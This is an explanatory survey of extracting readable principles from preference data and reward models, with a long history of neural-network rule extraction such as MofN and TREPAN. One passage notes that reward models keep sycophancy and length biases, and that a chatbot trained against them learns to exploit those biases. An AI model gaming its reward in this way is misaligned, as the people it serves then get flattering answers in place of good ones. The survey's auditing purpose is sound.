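# Extracting Explicit Principles from Preference Data and Reward Models

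## What it means to extract principles from preferences

Companies train chatbots partly on people's choices between answers. An annotator reads a question and two candidate replies and marks the better one. Developers collect tens of thousands of these choices, fit a reward model to predict them, and then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Extracting principles means working backwards from the choices, or from the reward model, to rules that a person can read, such as "prefer the more concise answer" or "prefer the answer that admits uncertainty".

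Work on extracting rules from trained models predates chatbots. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) reviewed 89 papers on getting if-then rules out of neural networks in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, and the earliest method they found dates from 1988. Most of those methods assume a fixed list of discrete inputs. A model of people's preferences between chatbot replies takes in passages of free text, so its readable rules have to be sentences, and something has to interpret them.

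### From choices to a score

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response that somebody preferred. The standard way to model such labels goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, starts from the idea that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that a judge picks *a* over *b* with a probability equal to *a*'s share of their combined strength. If each strength is the exponential of a score *r*, the formula becomes

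P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)),

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). If *a* scores 2 and *b* scores 1, then P(a beats b) = sigmoid(1), or about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73. Only the difference counts, so a score of 2 means nothing until there is another score to set beside it.

In a reward model, *r* is a neural network, usually an existing language model with a small final layer added that outputs one number for a whole response. Training on the preference pairs adjusts the network's weights to lower −log P(chosen beats rejected), which makes the observed choices more probable. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked *a* and 1.31 if the annotator picked *b*. Picking *b* would change the weights more because the model gave it a lower probability.

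A preference label records only which reply won, not why. If the winning reply was longer and more polite than the other, and also had the right date, any of those differences could explain the label. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that small classes influenced the choice, rather than a liking for names near the start of the alphabet. The Bradley-Terry model treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible cause. More data helps only if the features vary separately, with some long replies that are rude and some short ones that are polite.

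Training a reward model on preferences does not recover the reasons behind them. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that comparing two scores shows which response the model ranks higher, but not which behavior in the response produced the gap. What the model has learned is spread across its weights, where no one can read it directly.

### Why anyone wants the reasons

The main use of extracted principles is auditing. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models, including the state of the art, and found that they still had biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence, which earlier work had tried to fix. It also found new biases, such as a preference for the style of particular language models. A chatbot trained against such a reward model will learn to exploit its biases, so developers want to find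 them before training.

The labels can also be at fault. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) found that users of LMArena, a website where the public votes between anonymous chatbots, tend to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic content. Because the finding was a readable description, the researchers could use it to relabel the harmful examples. This raised the resulting reward model's score on a standard safety measure by 37% without reducing its overall performance.

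Other people want to correct what a model infers from their choices, which they cannot do when the inferences are expressed only as a vector of weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues showed participants, in plain words, what the model would infer from each choice they had just made, and let them correct it. The corrections further improved predictions of the participants' later choices.

Another reason to extract principles is accountability. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) argues that even when a company publishes its preference labels, "no one can feasibly understand or summarize the collective impact of so much information."

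### Labels, reward models and reasons

A sentence like "prefer the more concise answer" can describe three different things, and much confusion in this literature comes from sliding between them.

An extracted principle such as "prefer shorter responses" can describe the labels, a reward model fitted to them, or the annotators. As a description of the labels, it means that the shorter response tends to win in this dataset, which anyone can check by counting. As a description of the reward model, it means that shortening a response while holding the rest as fixed as possible raises its score. Researchers can check this with a counterfactual test, in which they rewrite responses and score them again. As a description of the annotators, it means that they chose the shorter answer because it was shorter. That is a claim about their thinking, and researchers can't settle it from the counts or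 the scores.

A reward model's preferences can differ from those in its labels because it starts as a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) claims that reward models keep value biases from this earlier training. A rule that describes the model perfectly may therefore describe something that no annotator expressed. Reward models also sometimes fail to learn a regularity that is present in the labels.

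A preference label may not match the annotator's reasons, because a choice can reflect habit, impulse or a slip as well as a preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues borrow the term "inversion problem" for the task of separating these influences. Asking annotators for their reasons might help, and one dataset allows a rough test. In part of Community Alignment, a collection of value-laden conversations, annotators wrote down why they preferred the response they chose. Movva and colleagues had already extracted short descriptions of how the paired responses differed, without looking at those notes. In 60.4% of 5,000 pairs, an annotator's note matched at least one of the four descriptions active for that pair, compared with 33.3% for four inactive descriptions.

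That is decent evidence that the descriptions are about something real, but weaker evidence about the annotators' reasons. A third of the notes matched random descriptions, so a match is a low bar. The notes may also be rationalizations, because psychologists have known since Nisbett and Wilson's work in 1977 that people are poor at reporting why they did things. Movva and colleagues write that their features correlate with the choices and may not cause them. The same caution applies to nearly every method in this field. These methods extract a description of labels or of a model, and calling it the annotators' reasons requires a further argument.

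### Constitutions, rubrics and judges

The reverse of extraction, producing preference labels from written principles, came first in the chatbot era, and much of the newer work's vocabulary comes from it. Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm, so they wrote a list of principles, which they called a constitution, and had a language model use it to produce the labels.

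Their procedure has two stages. In the first, a helpful but unguarded model answers a harmful request, criticizes its answer using a principle, and rewrites it. The developers then fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, that model writes two responses to each harmful prompt. A separate "feedback model" receives the conversation, one principle and the two responses, formatted as a multiple-choice question. One principle begins "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" and continues with an instruction to choose what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say. The probabilities that the feedback model gives to options A and B become the label, so a label can be 0.8 instead of a simple yes. The software drew one of 16 principles at random for each comparison. The researchers mixed the resulting 182,831 machine-labeled comparisons on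 harmlessness with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness. They then fit a reward model and trained the assistant against it, as in ordinary RLHF.

So the order is principles, then labels, then reward model. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from the labels and looks for a list of at most *n* principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of the labels as possible. The paper describes this as compression, and acknowledges that it is lossy and that more than one list may work equally well.

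Bai and colleagues argued that developers of a general assistant cannot avoid choosing some set of principles, even if the principles stay hidden or implicit. This is a reason to think that working backward from preferences to principles makes sense. It is also a good argument for writing principles down, but we still need experiments to determine whether the implicit ones are few or would fit on a page.

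An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to say which of two responses is better, with or without a constitution to guide it. A rubric is a set of grading criteria for the judge to apply, often with weights or a point scale, and some researchers write a new one for every prompt. Constitutions and rubrics are only text, so something has to turn them into decisions. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) call this the executor in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. It may be an LLM judge or something as simple as a majority vote among the principles. Any measure of how well the principles perform therefore measures the principles and their executor together.

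### Four measures

*Accuracy* is how often the extracted rules predict which response the human picked. It is measured on pairs that were not used to write the rules, because a long enough list of rules can fit chance patterns in any dataset.

*Fidelity* is how often the rules pick the response that the reward model scores higher. If the model is wrong, perfectly faithful rules will be wrong too, and an auditor wants this because the rules then reveal the model's mistakes.

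A principle's *coverage* is the share of pairs to which it applies. To measure it, Clifford and colleagues have a language model vote, for each principle and pair, for the first response, the second, or "not applicable". They compute a principle's accuracy only on the pairs it covers, which can make the principle look better than it is. For example, if a principle about conciseness applies to 40 of 100 pairs and gets 28 of them right, its accuracy is 70%. Used alone, with a coin toss for the other 60 pairs, it would get about 58 of the 100 right.

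*Completeness* comes from economics. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, define it as the fraction of the predictable variation in the data that a model captures. The motivation is that raw accuracy means little without knowing what was possible. In the 2019 working paper, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, they note that predicting the direction of a stock price correctly 55% of the time would be a striking success, while the same figure for the motion of the Earth would be dreadful. Their formula divides the reduction in error that a theory achieves over a naive guess by the reduction that the best possible predictor achieves over the same guess. When the measure is accuracy and the naive guess is a coin toss, this comes to

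completeness = (accuracy of the rules − 50%) / (accuracy of the best predictor − 50%).

In the working paper, a leading theory of how people value gambles was 95% complete despite large prediction errors, because most of those errors were noise that no theory using the same inputs could predict. The best model tested of how people imitate random sequences was only 24% complete.

### One hundred pairs

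Suppose we have a reward model, a list of rules with a fixed executor, and 100 unseen preference pairs, each with two possible labels.

| | Rules match the human label | Rules miss it |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward model matches the human label** | 61 | 15 |
| **Reward model misses it** | 5 | 19 |

The reward model's accuracy is 61 + 15 = 76%, and the rules' accuracy is 61 + 5 = 66%. Fidelity is 61 + 19 = 80%, because the rules and the reward model agree on the 61 pairs where both are right and the 19 where both are wrong. With only two labels, two wrong answers must be the same. Completeness, using the reward model in place of the best predictor, is (66 − 50) / (76 − 50) = 16/26, or about 62%.

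Fidelity and accuracy constrain each other only loosely. The rules and the model disagree on 20 pairs, and exactly one of them is right on each. With the same 80% fidelity, the rules could have scored anywhere from 56%, if the model had been right on all 20, to 96%, if the rules had been.

The rules and the model both miss 19 pairs, but if their mistakes were independent, they would share only about 8 misses (24% of 34%). The rules may have captured some of the model's quirks, or some labels may have been careless, so any sensible predictor would miss them. The table is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

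Completeness is the least reliable of these numbers because it depends on a best possible predictor, which nobody has. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate theirs with a lookup table, collecting many people's responses to the same question and predicting the most suitable answer for each question. Pairs of chatbot replies rarely recur, so researchers use a trained reward model as the ceiling instead. Movva and colleagues, for example, report that their readable features recover 67% of a reward model's gain over chance, scored by AUC, a measure of ranking quality on which chance is also 0.5. But a trained model only gives a lower bound on what is achievable. If a better one reached 84% on the 100 pairs above, the completeness of the same rules would drop from 62% to 47%.

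### The same words in other papers

The literature uses these terms loosely, and a reader who goes to the originals will trip over them. From here on the four words keep the meanings given above, whatever a particular paper calls the quantity. The main clashes are these:

- **Accuracy.** Findeis and colleagues call it "agreement". For Clifford and colleagues the accuracy of a whole constitution is "reconstruction accuracy", and plain "accuracy" is the per-principle figure on covered pairs.
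- **Fidelity.** The sense used here is the old one: *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) credits it to a 1995 survey by Andrews and colleagues. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls matching predictions "external" fidelity, and reserves "internal" fidelity for rules that reach their answers the way the model does, which is much harder to assess. Movva and colleagues use the word for something else again, the correlation between a feature's activity and the votes of a language model that has read only the feature's description.
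- **Completeness.** In El Mekkaoui and colleagues' review it means coverage. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) treats it as a synonym of fidelity, and means by both the question of whether the rules leave room for more than one network. Even the economists now have two versions: *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) renames the original measure "fitted completeness", because it scores a theory at its best-fitting settings, and adds a "probabilistic" one that marks a theory down when many of its possible settings fit badly.

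## Rule extraction from neural networks in the 1990s: gene promoters and TREPAN

Researchers were already judging extracted rules by accuracy and fidelity in the early 1990s, on networks far smaller than any reward model. A network of that time might have had a few thousand weights and a fixed list of inputs, such as the letters in a stretch of DNA or a patient's test results, and it sorted each case into one of a few classes. On many problems networks did this more accurately than programs that produced readable rules, and people wanted both accuracy and readability. Craven's doctoral thesis at the University of Wisconsin, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), explains why readability mattered. Users of a diagnostic program want to know how it arrives at its answers before they rely on it, and a network trained on scientific data may have learned a pattern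 that scientists would like to see.

A program can extract rules from a neural network in two ways. It can translate the network's weights into rules, one unit at a time, or it can ignore the weights, feed the network inputs, and fit a readable model to the outputs. Jude Shavlik's group at Wisconsin built a well-known example of each.

### Rules in, rules out

In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) used a neural network to repair existing rules. Their main test was on promoters, the short stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. They took 14 rules from the biological literature about which of DNA's four chemical letters (A, C, G and T) a promoter should have. Some rules concerned a site about 35 positions before the start of the gene, some a site about 10 positions before it, and some the "conformation", the twist of the DNA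 that lines up the two sites.

The rules required every listed letter to match, but real promoters vary, and none of the listed letters appears in all of them. On 106 sequences, half of them promoters, the rules recognized none of the promoters, so their accuracy was 50%.

A program called KBANN then turned the rules into a network. Each concept in the rules, such as the site at minus 35, became a unit, which adds up its weighted inputs and switches on if the total passes a threshold. Each condition in a rule became a heavily weighted connection to the unit. KBANN also added many connections with low weights so that training could use evidence the rules had missed. Ordinary training on labeled sequences then adjusted all the weights and thresholds.

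The resulting network had about 3,000 connections, but its units still had names, and the method depends on those names. If training has not much changed what a unit stands for, a rule that describes the unit can keep its name, and a biologist can read the rule.

### Reading the weights of one unit

To get the rules back out, the program also assumes that every unit is either fully on or fully off. Each unit then works like a yes-or-no rule, and the program only has to find when the unit is on.

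As an invented example, a unit has seven yes-or-no inputs. The weights are 4.1 for A, 4.0 for B, 4.0 for C, 3.9 for D, 0.6 for E, 0.5 for F and 0.4 for G, and the threshold is 7. A true input adds its weight to the total, and a false one adds nothing.

The older approach, which Towell and Shavlik call SUBSET, looks for every set of inputs whose weights are enough to pass the threshold. In this example no single input is enough, but A and B together give 8.1, so "if A and B, then on" is a rule, and so is each of the other five pairs from A, B, C and D. The number of subsets to search doubles with each added input, from 128 for seven inputs to more than a million for twenty. The promoter network had 228 input units, one for each possible letter at each of 57 positions. SUBSET programs therefore limit the search, but they still produce a great many rules. A 1988 program by Saito and Nakano allowed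 at most four conditions per rule and still extracted over 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs.

The six rules for the invented unit amount to one: any two of A, B, C and D. This is an m-of-n rule, which holds when at least *m* of *n* listed conditions hold. An ordinary "and" is the case where *m* equals *n*, and an ordinary "or" is the case where *m* is 1. Towell and Shavlik had noticed that SUBSET's long lists were often m-of-n rules in disguise, so they wrote an algorithm, MofN, that looks for them directly. It goes through six steps:

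1. **Group similar weights.** MofN merges the closest weights into clusters and stops when no two clusters are within 0.25 of each other. Here it gets {A, B, C, D} and {E, F, G}.
2. **Average each group.** A to D now all weigh 4.0, and E to G all weigh 0.5.
3. **Drop groups that cannot matter.** E, F and G add at most 1.5 between them. One strong input plus all three weak ones gives 5.5, which is under 7, and two strong inputs give 8 with no help. The weak group never changes the outcome, so MofN deletes it. It also goes through the training examples and deletes any group that no example needs.
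4. **Retrain the thresholds.** The earlier steps can shift the point at which a unit switches on, so MofN freezes the weights and adjusts the thresholds. Here 7 still works.
5. **Write the unit as a rule.** The unit is on if 4.0 × (number true among A, B, C, D) is more than 7.
6. **Simplify.** The arithmetic reduces to "at least 2 of {A, B, C, D}". If getting rid of the arithmetic would take more than five rules, MofN keeps the arithmetic.

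MofN is fast because it considers only groups of inputs, not individual subsets. Averaging can introduce errors, though. If the threshold were 4.85, the weak inputs would matter, and the same steps would give "any 2 of {A, B, C, D}, or any 1 of them with any 2 of {E, F, G}". That rule switches on for D, F and G, but their real weights add up to 4.8, so the unit stays off. This is the only one of the 128 possible inputs that the rule gets wrong. Changing the rule's threshold would not fix it, because averaging has made D, F and G interchangeable with A, E and F, which do turn the unit on. Towell and Shavlik accept such errors and write that no method can rule them out short of copying the network.

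### How the promoter rules did

The researchers tested on promoters and on a second DNA task, finding splice junctions, the boundaries where a cell cuts out unneeded DNA on the way to making a protein. They used 1,000 of their 3,190 splice-junction examples. The textbook rules for splice junctions got 61% right. The researchers trained on nine tenths of the data and measured accuracy on the remaining tenth, repeating this with a different tenth each time until they had tested on every example.

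On promoters, the MofN rules were about as accurate as the network they came from and significantly more accurate than the SUBSET rules. They were also significantly more accurate than rules from three programs that don't use a network: EITHER, which edits existing rules directly; C4.5, a standard decision-tree learner; and LINUS, which gives C4.5 the textbook rules as extra inputs. On splice junctions, the network, MofN, C4.5 and LINUS tied, and only SUBSET was clearly worse.

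MofN's rule sets were also much smaller than SUBSET's, which had 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. When Towell and Shavlik trained a network on all the promoter data, MofN reduced it to nine rules, five fewer than the biologists started with. One of these requires at least two of three particular letters near position minus 10 and forbids certain letters at nearby positions. The "conformation" rules disappeared because the trained network no longer used them. EITHER also dropped them, and the researchers took this as evidence against the biological hypothesis behind them.

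Craven later gave exact figures for a version of MofN on a larger set of 468 promoter sequences. The network was 92.1% accurate, the extracted rules 88.9%, and a C4.5 decision tree 83.1%. The extracted rule sets averaged only about eight rules, but these contained about 120 conditions in total.

The MofN rules had high overall fidelity, matching the network on 99% of the promoter sequences and 93% of the splice junctions it had trained on, compared with 87% and 86% for SUBSET. When the network was wrong, however, the MofN rules agreed with it only 10% of the time on promoters and 31% on splice junctions. These two figures rest on few cases, since the network made mistakes on only a few percent of its training examples. Still, rules like these are a problem for anyone who wants to audit a model, because they reproduce what the network gets right and leave out most of its errors.

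In tests that Towell and Shavlik reported in 1991 in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, the rules extracted by MofN sometimes did better than the network on new sequences. They have a good explanation, which is that a trained network has many small weights that fit accidents of the training data, and MofN throws most of them away. When they changed the training so that the network fit fewer accidents, the advantage disappeared. Removing these weights helps if the goal is a good set of rules for promoters, but it hides part of what the network does.

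Nobody knows the true rule for promoters, so the researchers also ran MofN on artificial tasks with known rules. In one, a figure belongs to the class if exactly two of its six features have a particular value, such as a round head or a red jacket. This takes 15 ordinary if-then rules with six conditions each, but only one rule that counts, which requires at least two of the values and not at least three. The researchers built networks from deliberately damaged versions of the rule, trained them, and extracted rules again. For seven of the 15 damaged versions, the network failed to learn its training data. For the rest, whenever the extracted rules classified every figure correctly, they were the original rule.

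MofN's creators acknowledge that it is seriously limited because the network has to start from rules. Towell had found in his thesis that MofN did not extract small, accurate rule sets from ordinary networks, whose weights do not fall into neat clusters. Craven tried to fix this by adding a training term that pulls weights into clusters. On promoters, ordinary networks did just as well without this term. On a harder task, predicting the stress in English words, clustering removed about 108 conditions from the rules, but more than 600 remained.

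### TREPAN: leaving the network closed

Craven and Shavlik stopped using the network's weights to extract rules. They had already treated rule extraction as a learning problem in their 1994 paper, *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*. A learner normally has to infer a pattern from a fixed set of labeled examples. But if the pattern is the behavior of a trained network, the learner can get a label for any input by running the network.

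TREPAN, the algorithm that came out of this idea, builds a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a classification. The name stands for "trees parroting networks". Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), call the network an oracle because its only role is to supply labels. TREPAN first replaces the true labels of the training examples with the network's, then treats those as correct even where they are wrong.

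Ordinary decision-tree learners have less data for choosing each question as the tree grows. After four rounds of yes-or-no questions, a set of 303 patients is split into branches of about 19 on average, and the learner must choose each branch's next question from those few patients. TREPAN adds generated instances. It draws a value for each feature using the frequencies in the training data, subject to the answers that lead to that branch, and the neural network labels the resulting instance. In the experiments, TREPAN considered at least 1,000 instances, real and generated, before choosing each question.

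**Best-first growth.** Most tree learners finish one branch before starting the next. TREPAN always expands the spot where the tree has most to gain in fidelity, which it estimates as

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the share of instances that arrive at node *n*, and fidelity(n) is how often the tree matches the network on those. Suppose 40% of instances reach one node, where the tree already matches the network 95% of the time. Its score is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. Another node gets only 10% of instances but matches just 70% of the time, so its score is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, and TREPAN expands that one first.

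**m-of-n splits.** A question in a TREPAN tree can be an m-of-n test, which holds when at least *m* of its *n* conditions are true. The paper's example, 2-of-{a, not b, c}, holds if *a* is true and *b* false, if *a* and *c* are both true, or if *b* is false and *c* true, so one question covers three branches of an ordinary tree. TREPAN builds these tests greedily, starting with the best single-feature question. It then adds conditions one at a time, either leaving *m* unchanged or raising it by one, as long as each addition makes the question better at separating the network's classes.

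TREPAN stops splitting a node and assigns it a class once it is confident that nearly all the cases reaching the node belong to that class. In the experiments, this meant 95% confidence that at least 95% of the cases did. By the formula in Craven's thesis, that takes about 52 instances in a row with the same label. If one of them differs, TREPAN goes on splitting. TREPAN also limits the size of the tree, and the researchers set the limit at 15 internal nodes (questions), the number in a full tree four questions deep.

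### What the trees captured

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four problems: diagnosing heart disease in 303 patients, recognizing promoters, recognizing stretches of DNA that code for proteins, and predicting US Congress members' party from their votes. They compared it with C4.5 and with ID2-of-3, a tree learner that uses m-of-n questions but learns directly from the data. All figures are percentages on unseen cases. The last column is calculated from the others, using the fact that with two classes, the share of cases where the tree and the network are both wrong is half of (fidelity − network accuracy − tree accuracy + 100).

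| Problem | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Network's mistakes that the tree repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 74.6 | 81.8 | 94.1 | 90 |
| Promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 83.5 | 87.6 | 85.7 | 40 |
| Protein coding | 94.1 | 90.3 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 92.4 | 58 |
| Voting | 92.2 | 89.2 | 87.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 83 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than the trees that C4.5 and ID2-of-3 learned from the data, and the difference was statistically significant on every dataset except promoters. On heart disease, TREPAN closed most of the accuracy gap between C4.5 and the network. The m-of-n questions explain only part of that gain, because ID2-of-3 also used them and reached only 74.6%. Most of the gain seems to have come from the network's labels. The network smooths out noise in the records of a few hundred patients,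 so its labels produce a better tree than the records themselves do. Later work on distilling networks into trees built on this finding.

The last column shows that a tree can have fairly high fidelity and still miss most of the network's mistakes. On heart disease, the tree reproduced about nine in ten of them, so a doctor reading it would see most of what was wrong with the network. On promoters, fidelity was 85.7%, but the tree reproduced only two in five of the mistakes, so an auditor relying on it would have missed the rest.

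Larger trees did not help on promoters. When Craven later allowed up to 31 questions, fidelity stayed at 89.1%. His thesis attributes this to the promoter networks giving weight to a large share of the 57 positions, which a tree has to check in sequence. A proof in a later section confirms that decision trees represent this kind of counting badly.

Craven also removed parts of TREPAN one at a time to see which mattered. Without the generated instances, fidelity fell on three of six problems. Growing the tree level by level instead of best-first made no noticeable difference, so the formula above mostly gives finer control over the tree's size.

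On a problem of diagnosing telephone line faults, TREPAN's fidelity to the network rose from 89.3% to over 95% when it didn't use generated instances. The measurements on a telephone line depend on each other, but TREPAN sampled each one almost independently. As a result, it queried the network on some combinations of measurements that real lines don't produce. Any method that probes a model with generated inputs runs the same risk.

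An experiment with a network that predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark shows another limit of fidelity as a measure. The extracted tree agreed with the network about the direction of the next day's change on only about 80% of days, yet simulated trading on the tree's predictions earned and lost money in much the same pattern as trading on the network's. Fidelity counts every disagreement equally, but many of these disagreements fell on days when little money was at stake.

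### Counting symbols in place of asking readers

Both teams claimed that their rules were comprehensible, but neither reported testing this with people. Craven and Shavlik instead counted the questions and symbols in each tree, with a single-feature question counting as one symbol and an m-of-n question as *n* symbols. On the protein problem, C4.5's tree had 155 questions, while TREPAN's had 10 questions and 36 symbols. On the other three problems, C4.5's trees had between 11 and 20 symbols and TREPAN's had between 21 and 24. Craven and Shavlik concluded from these counts that TREPAN's trees were as comprehensible as ordinary ones.

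The idea that shorter descriptions are easier to understand is only a reasonable guess. A tree of 10 questions is certainly easier to take in than one of 155, but it is much less clear that a symbol inside an m-of-n question is as easy to understand as a symbol standing alone. A 3-of-6 question counts as six symbols, yet any of 20 different triples of conditions can satisfy it, and a reader who wants to know why a case passed has to work out which one did. Craven acknowledges this, calling the link between short descriptions and comprehensible ones an underlying premise of the experiments.

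Towell and Shavlik also counted rules and conditions, and admitted that comprehensibility is "an ill-defined concept". Some of their rules are hard to read. One for the site at minus 35 multiplies the number of matches with one pattern by 5.1, adds 3.1 times the matches with another, subtracts 1.9 times the matches with a third and 3.1 times the matches with a fourth, and checks whether the total exceeds 10. They called the rules "somewhat murky", though much clearer than 3,000 connections, and pointed out that biologists already used tables of weights that looked very similar. That is probably their best argument, because readability depends on the reader, and these readers were used to the format.

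### A vocabulary for comparing methods

By 1995 there were enough of these programs to need sorting. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, produced the scheme that much of the field adopted. Duch's tutorial *Neural methods of knowledge extraction* summarizes its criteria:

- **Expressive power:** what kind of rules the method can produce, such as plain if-then rules or m-of-n rules.
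- **Quality:** the accuracy, fidelity, comprehensibility and consistency of the rules. Consistency means that rule sets extracted after separate training runs classify new cases alike.
- **Translucency:** how far the method looks inside the network.
- **Algorithmic complexity:** how much computation the method needs.
- **Special training:** whether the network has to learn in some particular way first.
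- **Linguistic variables:** how the method treats inputs such as "low" or "high".

Translucency has remained in use the longest. "Decompositional" methods, such as MofN, translate individual units into rules. "Pedagogical" methods, such as TREPAN, treat the network as a closed box and use it as a teacher. "Eclectic" methods combine the two approaches.

Reading the weights ties a method to a particular kind of network. Craven adds that such methods tend to produce more rules as the network gets bigger, even if the larger network computes something no more complicated. Querying the network works on any model, but only reveals its behavior on the inputs tested. TREPAN's 94.1% fidelity on test patients, for example, doesn't guarantee that it will agree with the network on the next patient.

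### Rules that come with a proof

A third line of work aimed at that guarantee. *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (Thrun, 1995) describes validity interval analysis, a method that can prove that a rule holds for every input it covers. In a distributed representation, no hidden unit has a clear meaning of its own, so rules can't be read off single units.

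The method proves a rule by assuming it is false and deriving a contradiction. For the earlier seven-input unit with a threshold of 7, the rule "if A and B, the unit is on" is false only if the unit can be off when A and B are true. The total must be at most 7 for the unit to be off. But A and B contribute 8.1 and none of the other weights is negative, so the total is at least 8.1. This contradiction proves the rule for all 32 settings of the remaining inputs without trying any of them.

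In a network with several layers, the method gives every unit an interval that its activation must lie in. To test a rule such as "if the inputs are in this range, the class is C", it sets the input intervals to that range and the output interval to match the assumption that the class is not C. It then works forward and backward through the layers, tightening each unit's interval with linear programming, a standard technique for finding the largest and smallest values of a sum under given limits. If the intervals become impossible to satisfy, the assumption was false and the rule holds.

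If the method finds no contradiction, however, the rule may still be true, because it treats each layer separately and so allows for combinations of activations that the network could never produce. Thrun found rules by starting from a single input, for which the rule is trivially correct, and gradually widening the range of inputs for as long as the proof still worked.

Thrun's test was a network that modeled a robot arm with five joints, mounted on a table. Some positions of the joints would drive the arm into the table, and the rules were to separate safe positions from unsafe ones. One rule says that if the second joint is at no more than 90.5 degrees and the third at no more than 27.3, the position is safe, whatever the other three joints are doing. That rule alone covers 17.1% of all positions. Together, however, the rules hit steeply diminishing returns:

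| Rules extracted | Share of positions covered (%) |
|---|---|
| First 10 | 30.2 |
| First 100 | 47.8 |
| First 1,000 | 61.6 |
| First 10,000 | 84.4 |

The rules match the network exactly wherever they apply, so their only shortfall is that they don't cover every position. Each rule describes a box, but the border between safe and unsafe positions is curved, so rules near the border have to be tiny and no finite number of them can fill the space. Thrun doubted that a short, exact rule set would exist for networks in general, and wrote that "Neural networks are their own best description".

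Validity interval analysis also proves rules about the network's behavior rather than the arm's, so if the network wrongly classifies a position as safe, the analysis can prove a rule that classifies the position as safe.

### Why short rule sets are hard to find

Even when a short rule set exists, finding it may be infeasible. Golea (1996), in *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying*, showed that finding the smallest set of if-then rules equivalent to a trained network is NP-hard, which means that no known method is both fast and correct for every network.

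Finding the smallest rule set that matches a neural network is NP-hard. The textbook NP-hard problem is deciding whether any assignment of many yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of constraints. A small network with a few layers of threshold units can check an assignment and switch on only if every constraint holds. If no assignment works, the network never switches on, and its smallest rule set is "always off". A fast method for finding smallest rule sets would therefore solve every such problem quickly. Learning a smallest rule set directly from data is also NP-hard in many cases, so avoiding the network doesn't remove the difficulty.

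These worst-case results don't rule out finding good rules for a particular network, but they explain why every method in this section takes shortcuts. MofN averages weights, SUBSET stops after a set number of rules, and TREPAN selects its questions greedily. TREPAN also never uses the same feature in two m-of-n questions along one branch, because generating an instance that satisfies several overlapping questions can become this kind of hard problem. A long list of extracted rules therefore does not show that the network is complicated, since the program may have missed a shorter list.

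### What held the field back

Craven and Shavlik (1999), who built TREPAN, argued in the working paper *Rule Extraction: Where Do We Go from Here?* that rule extraction had made less of an impact than it should have after nearly ten years of active research. Craven's thesis contains the detailed diagnosis, which attributes the problem mainly to two weaknesses.

One limitation was that many methods only worked on networks with a special structure or special training. Craven objected that people used networks for problems where ordinary training gave the best results, and a specially trained network might lose that advantage. Many methods also assumed that hidden units are either fully on or fully off, or accepted only yes-or-no inputs.

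The other was poor scaling, both in computing time and in output length. The methods that made the fewest assumptions tended to scale worst, and Craven gives validity interval analysis as the example. Few methods let the user trade some fidelity for a shorter description, which matters if no description is both short and exact.

TREPAN did well on both counts. It worked on a group of 20 networks with over 10,000 parameters in total, and the user could set the size of the tree. It only partly succeeded on the promoter problem, because no reasonably sized tree matched what the networks were doing. For such cases, Craven suggested continuing to query the network but expressing the answer in a form other than a decision tree.

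## Distilling networks and reward functions into decision trees

TREPAN could build a tree of questions about test results or letters of DNA because every input to its networks was already a named feature. The networks that spread in the 2010s took in pixels, and today's reward models take in text. Single pixels and word fragments make poor subjects for such questions, so methods for extracting trees from these networks either let the tree learn its own questions from the raw input or gave it a prepared list of named measurements.

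### A tree that learns its own questions

In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017), Frosst and Hinton, then at Google Brain, trained a decision tree to copy a neural network's outputs. They argued that interpreting hidden units one by one is hopeless because the effect of any unit depends on all the others in its layer. They used a tree because a path down it is a short series of decisions about the input itself.

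Each node in their tree has a filter, which is one weight for every pixel in the image. The node multiplies each pixel's brightness by its weight, adds up the results and a constant, and turns the total into a probability with the sigmoid function:

P(go right) = sigmoid(β(x · w + b)),

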